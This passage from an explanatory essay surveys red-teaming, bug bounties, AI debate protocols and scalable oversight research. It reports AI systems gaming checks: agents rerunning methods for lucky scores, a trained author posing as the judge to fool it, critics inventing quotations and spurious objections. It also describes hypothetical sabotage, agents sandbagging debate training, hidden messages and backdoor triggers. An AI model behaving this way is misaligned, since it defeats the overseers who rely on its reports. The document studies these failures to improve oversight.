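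Some of the hidden tests were fairly close to the visible ones, though. Those for power-seeking and privacy were separate parts of tests the agents were already using. The repairs may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Their scores on this fell in all ten cases, by up to 12 percentage points. Each drop could have been chance, but the study's check for side effects would have missed any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

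For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the agents could try repeatedly, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method to get a lucky score.

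Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score itself, so this result is weaker evidence of a general improvement than the hidden tests were. The researchers did not check whether any of the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The approach can't help with failures that nobody has thought to measure, because it requires a test for each failure.

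### Security theatre or a higher price?

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little to improve safety. They still consider it useful as one of several kinds of evaluation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that testers focus too narrowly on flaws in the model itself. Anthropic's 2025 test supports this point. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak came from a mistake in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after the filter had flagged it.

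In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes attacking whole products as a real adversary would. It says repeated rounds of attack and repair make attacks more expensive but don't guarantee that they will fail.

The evidence fits Microsoft's view better, at least where a company keeps investing in its defences. Increasing the time an attack takes from ten minutes to seven hours is a real gain, even though the attack still succeeds. But Feffer and Sinha's warning applies whenever a developer treats a red team's failure to find a jailbreak as proof that none exists. Outside experts broke one system after more than half a million attempts had failed to produce a complete universal jailbreak.

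Raising the price of an attack deters some attackers more than others. A cost of $14,000 would deter most curious people, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. A higher price also doesn't help when a model misbehaves without being attacked, as Hubinger's models did when their input contained the trigger.

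## Can debate make a critic's silence informative?

A red team's clean report is hard to interpret partly because the testers may have stopped early or kept a flaw to themselves. Paying for flaws makes both less likely. In 2002 Stuart Schechter proposed using such payments, known as bug bounties, to measure security. A company would offer a reward for a new flaw and raise it until somebody claimed it. If a $50,000 reward goes unclaimed, finding a flaw probably costs more than that.

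A researcher will look for a flaw if the reward multiplied by the chance of finding one is more than the cost of looking. If a month's work costs $10,000, an unclaimed reward of $50,000 suggests that nobody put the chance of finding a flaw in that month above 20%. This reasoning fails if skilled people haven't heard of the offer or can get more from a criminal buyer. An unclaimed reward is also evidence only of how hard the next flaw is to find, not of how many there are.

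Bounties suit software because the company can run the reported input and see whether it should pay. When the reported flaw is in a research argument, someone has to judge whether the objection is correct. Debate is an attempt to make rewards work for research arguments too.

### A critic that wins by finding flaws

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. In a find-and-fix loop, one system would write the work and the other would attack it. The critic could be as able as the writer, perhaps because both are copies of one model, and would earn a reward for every flaw the judge accepts. If such a critic reports no flaws, there is probably none that a system of that ability can both find and demonstrate.

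*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. A critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the critic disputes the step that calls a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company's servers run a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

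The proposal assumes that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend. An author who defends a false claim must support it with other claims, at least one of them also false. The critic can challenge that one, and the process repeats until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check directly. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument is six levels deep, it ends in a million simple claims, but the debate takes only six rounds and the judge checks only one of the million. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that this works if both sides play perfectly, but perfect play requires the critic to always know which of the ten supporting claims is false.

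### Errors that neither side can locate

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up naturally in their experiments with debate. An author can present an argument containing an error that neither the author nor the critic can find.

Their example concerns prime numbers. By a theorem of Fermat's, if 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can do a similar test on a 600-digit number in moments, but if the number is the product of two large primes, no published method can find them in a reasonable time.

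Suppose the author claims that such a number is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the author divides the candidates up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows one of these ten claims is false, but not which one. It has to guess a range, which the author then divides into ten again. Reaching a single candidate takes about 300 rounds, and the chance of guessing correctly every time is about one in 10^300. The judge will almost certainly check a number that isn't a factor, and the author will win.

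In this case, the critic could show the judge the test result. Often its reason for suspicion will be harder to check, and it can honestly say only that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge can't simply accept that, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any correct argument.

One solution, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras turned into a protocol in 2024, is to make the author write out the whole argument in enough detail to answer any objection. For software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which would give up the main advantage of debate.

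### Paying the author to correct the critic's doubts

Prover–estimator debate lets the critic express doubt without locating the error. The author, called the prover, makes a claim, and the critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that it is true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
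2. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the current claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover earns a reward in proportion to the difference. If it moves the other way, the prover loses by the same amount.
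5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round.

In the last round, a human judges a claim directly, and that judgment replaces the new probability. The prover also earns a small reward at the start if the estimator's first probability favours the prover's answer.

Suppose a false claim rests on ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false. The estimator knows this, but neither side knows which one is false. The estimator can therefore consistently give the main claim a probability of 0% and each smaller claim 90%. Whichever smaller claim the prover chooses, it can't show that 90% is unreasonable. If it splits that claim into ten in the same way, the estimator gives each part 99%. When the human confirms one of the parts, the estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the prover earns almost nothing.

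An honest prover can do better if the estimator gives a true claim too low a probability. Suppose the main claim is true but the estimator gives it 30%. If the estimator then gives the supporting claims high probabilities, these imply a much higher figure than 30% for the main claim, and the prover is rewarded for the difference. If the estimator keeps those probabilities low, the prover can pick one of the supporting claims and keep breaking it down until it reaches a claim that the human confirms.

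This fails if the conclusion needs all ten supporting claims. The estimator can then assign a 70% chance to exactly one of them being false, which lowers the probability of each claim by only 7 points. The prover's argument is correct but looks just like the obfuscated one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If ten claims all have to be true, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do, ρ is only 4, because ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. To lower its probability for this conclusion by 70 points, the estimator must lower its probabilities for the supporting studies by 17.5 points on average, which gives the prover more to win.

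If the prover knows the answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable, it can guarantee itself a minimum average reward, whatever the estimator does. If the prover is often wrong, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep the prover's average reward below that minimum. The second guarantee doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may make an honest prover lose the debate but doesn't help a dishonest one. The proven limit on the estimator's extra computation grows at least eightfold with each additional supporting claim, so the number of claims per round must stay small.

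The guarantees concern average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular question. They also assume that human judgments in the last round are correct. For mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a long proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs in Lean and using debate for claims that are harder to formalise.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and became co-authors.

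### Letting chance choose where to look

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The author breaks the claim into smaller claims and states whether each is true. The critic then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, the author loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks one of the smaller claims at random, with more influential claims more likely to be chosen, and the author must defend it in the same way. After an agreed number of rounds, a human judges the last claim.

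With the 60 studies, the critic picks one of the 40 that supposedly support the drug. If the conclusion is false, at least ten of those answers are false, so the critic has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one, even without knowing which ones they are. If the author claims that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one mistake would overturn the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50. An author who relies on such a narrow majority loses. So does the author who divides the possible factors of a large number into many ranges, because a single false answer changes the conclusion.

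After d rounds, the critic catches a false claim with probability at least

1/ρ^d

whatever the author does. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is one in 64. If the two sides hold 300 debates about the same claim, a false claim survives them all less than 1% of the time. These misses can be multiplied together because, as in Freivalds' test for matrices, the critic makes new random choices each time. If every claim rested on 60 others, checking the whole argument would mean judging 216,000 claims instead of 300.

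Here, a series of clean reports has a known strength as evidence, and that strength applies to each individual claim rather than to an average over many. Honest play is each side's best strategy, however the other plays. An honest author can always win if it has an argument within the sensitivity limit and can answer every smaller claim correctly. Li and colleagues proved that, for such arguments, no protocol that uses the human only to answer questions can need far fewer human judgments than this one.

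The calculation assumes that the human never errs on the final claims. If the human rejected 2% of true ones, an honest author would lose about 6 of the 300 debates, so a single loss would no longer show that the original claim was false. If the human reliably believes a certain kind of false claim, a dishonest author can build its argument from claims of that kind and may win every time.

### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

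Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics with judges that make mistakes. A strong model attempted a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one condition, the strong model defended its own solution. In the other, a second copy of the strong model joined as a critic, free to agree or disagree. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions.

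| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences could easily be chance, and a simpler prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. A critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Neither condition held for the last two pairs. The gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, compared with 16–31% of those it reached with one.

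When the critic helped, the whole gain came from its first message. Letting the two sides answer each other left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged. One independent critique may therefore be enough for a find-and-fix loop that needs only a verdict.

The critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, not by inventing objections, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the theory of debate would suggest. But nobody had trained these models to win debates, so the experiment did not test whether rewards would make the critics look harder for errors.

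### Training a critic to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train models to win. They used mathematics problems with known answers but kept the answers out of the training. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both author and critic, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted on each solution eight times. The author's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. For comparison, they also trained the same model as an author with no critic.

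Without a critic, the author learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
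| Known answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because in a field without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

Less encouragingly, the critic often conceded early in training that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because only an objection could win votes. It also increasingly complained about ambiguous wording in the problems. A critic with these rewards is almost never silent, so a developer has to rely on the judge's verdict to tell a sound solution from a flawed one.

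In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write at such length that it won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but could also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

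When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and shortening its answers, the critic began to invent quotations from the author. Letting the author rebut the critic then helped, although it had made no difference with the stronger judge. In another test, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic learned slowly, although a model trained to classify the solutions directly did so accurately. Being able to recognise an error is evidently not enough to convince a weaker judge of it.

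Alternatively, the two sides can cooperate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models look for the source of their disagreement and change their answers if persuaded. Weaker judges then chose the right answer to expert-level questions 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. But the method assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, which a user can't assume of an untrusted critic.

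### Research proposals

Unlike mathematics problems, research proposals have no answer key, so nobody can look up which of two is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers rated each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterward, agreement was 68% on judgments in which the researcher was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another expert would agree on these pairs 77% of the time.

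The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and most of the others agreed on close to 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each result is uncertain by about ten percentage points. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models used little computation and no web search.

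Baig and colleagues also analysed why the experts disagreed.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
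| Other | 19% |

A critic could help with misreadings and unknown earlier work by quoting the relevant passage or paper, which anyone can then check. Those two causes account for about a quarter of the disagreements. Different expectations about a technique may take an experiment to resolve, and different priorities might remain even then.

### When the judge can't tell whether a flaw is real

An unreliable judge also weakens the critic's incentive to search. Suppose a critic gains $50,000 when the judge accepts an objection and loses $50,000 when the judge rejects it. If the judge is right with probability j, reporting a real flaw brings the critic an average of

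(2j − 1) × $50,000

and an invented flaw loses it the same amount. With a judge who is right 95% of the time, a real flaw is worth $45,000. At 77% it is worth $27,000, at 60% only $10,000, and at 50% nothing. A critic that would have to spend $15,000 to find a flaw would do so for the first two judges but not for the others. The same silence therefore means less when the judge is worse. *TASTE* measured choices between whole proposals, so its 77% and 60% may not apply to individual objections, but they show how much the judge's accuracy could matter.

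Without the penalty, ten invented objections would earn the critic four rewards from the 60% judge. But the penalty deters invention only if the critic can't predict the judge's mistakes. In *TASTE*, showing the same two proposals in the opposite order changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 points. A critic trained long enough against such a judge would probably learn to exploit biases like this.

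A find-and-fix loop can still narrow a vague dispute. In the example from Bowkis and colleagues, a critic objects that two experiments in a safety assessment rest on the same assumption. Debate might establish that both used the same data, which anyone can check, but not how much this weakens the conclusion. The loop should then record the objection as unresolved, ideally with an experiment that would settle it, instead of letting the author revise the text until the critic stops objecting. A list of unresolved objections is more useful to someone deciding whether to release the system than a clean report from a judge who couldn't assess those objections.

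### A safety case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out how debate might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent's developers train it through debate and continue the training while it is in use.

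The argument depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate means the agent is mostly honest, the agent doesn't become much less honest during use, and the company can tolerate some errors.

Buhl and colleagues present this as a sketch with open problems. The first claim could fail if training never leads the agent to try the winning strategies, which a dishonest agent might deliberately avoid. The second needs a solution to obfuscated arguments and a judge with no exploitable errors. The newer protocols help with obfuscation, but only for arguments that are stable enough, and they still depend on the human being right about the final claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that debaters might hide information in how they break up a claim.

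The fourth claim limits what the company can use the agent for. If the agent makes thousands of small research decisions, a few dishonest ones may do little harm, and other checks may catch them. The argument doesn't cover a decision where a single false answer would be catastrophic, such as whether a more powerful successor is safe to release.
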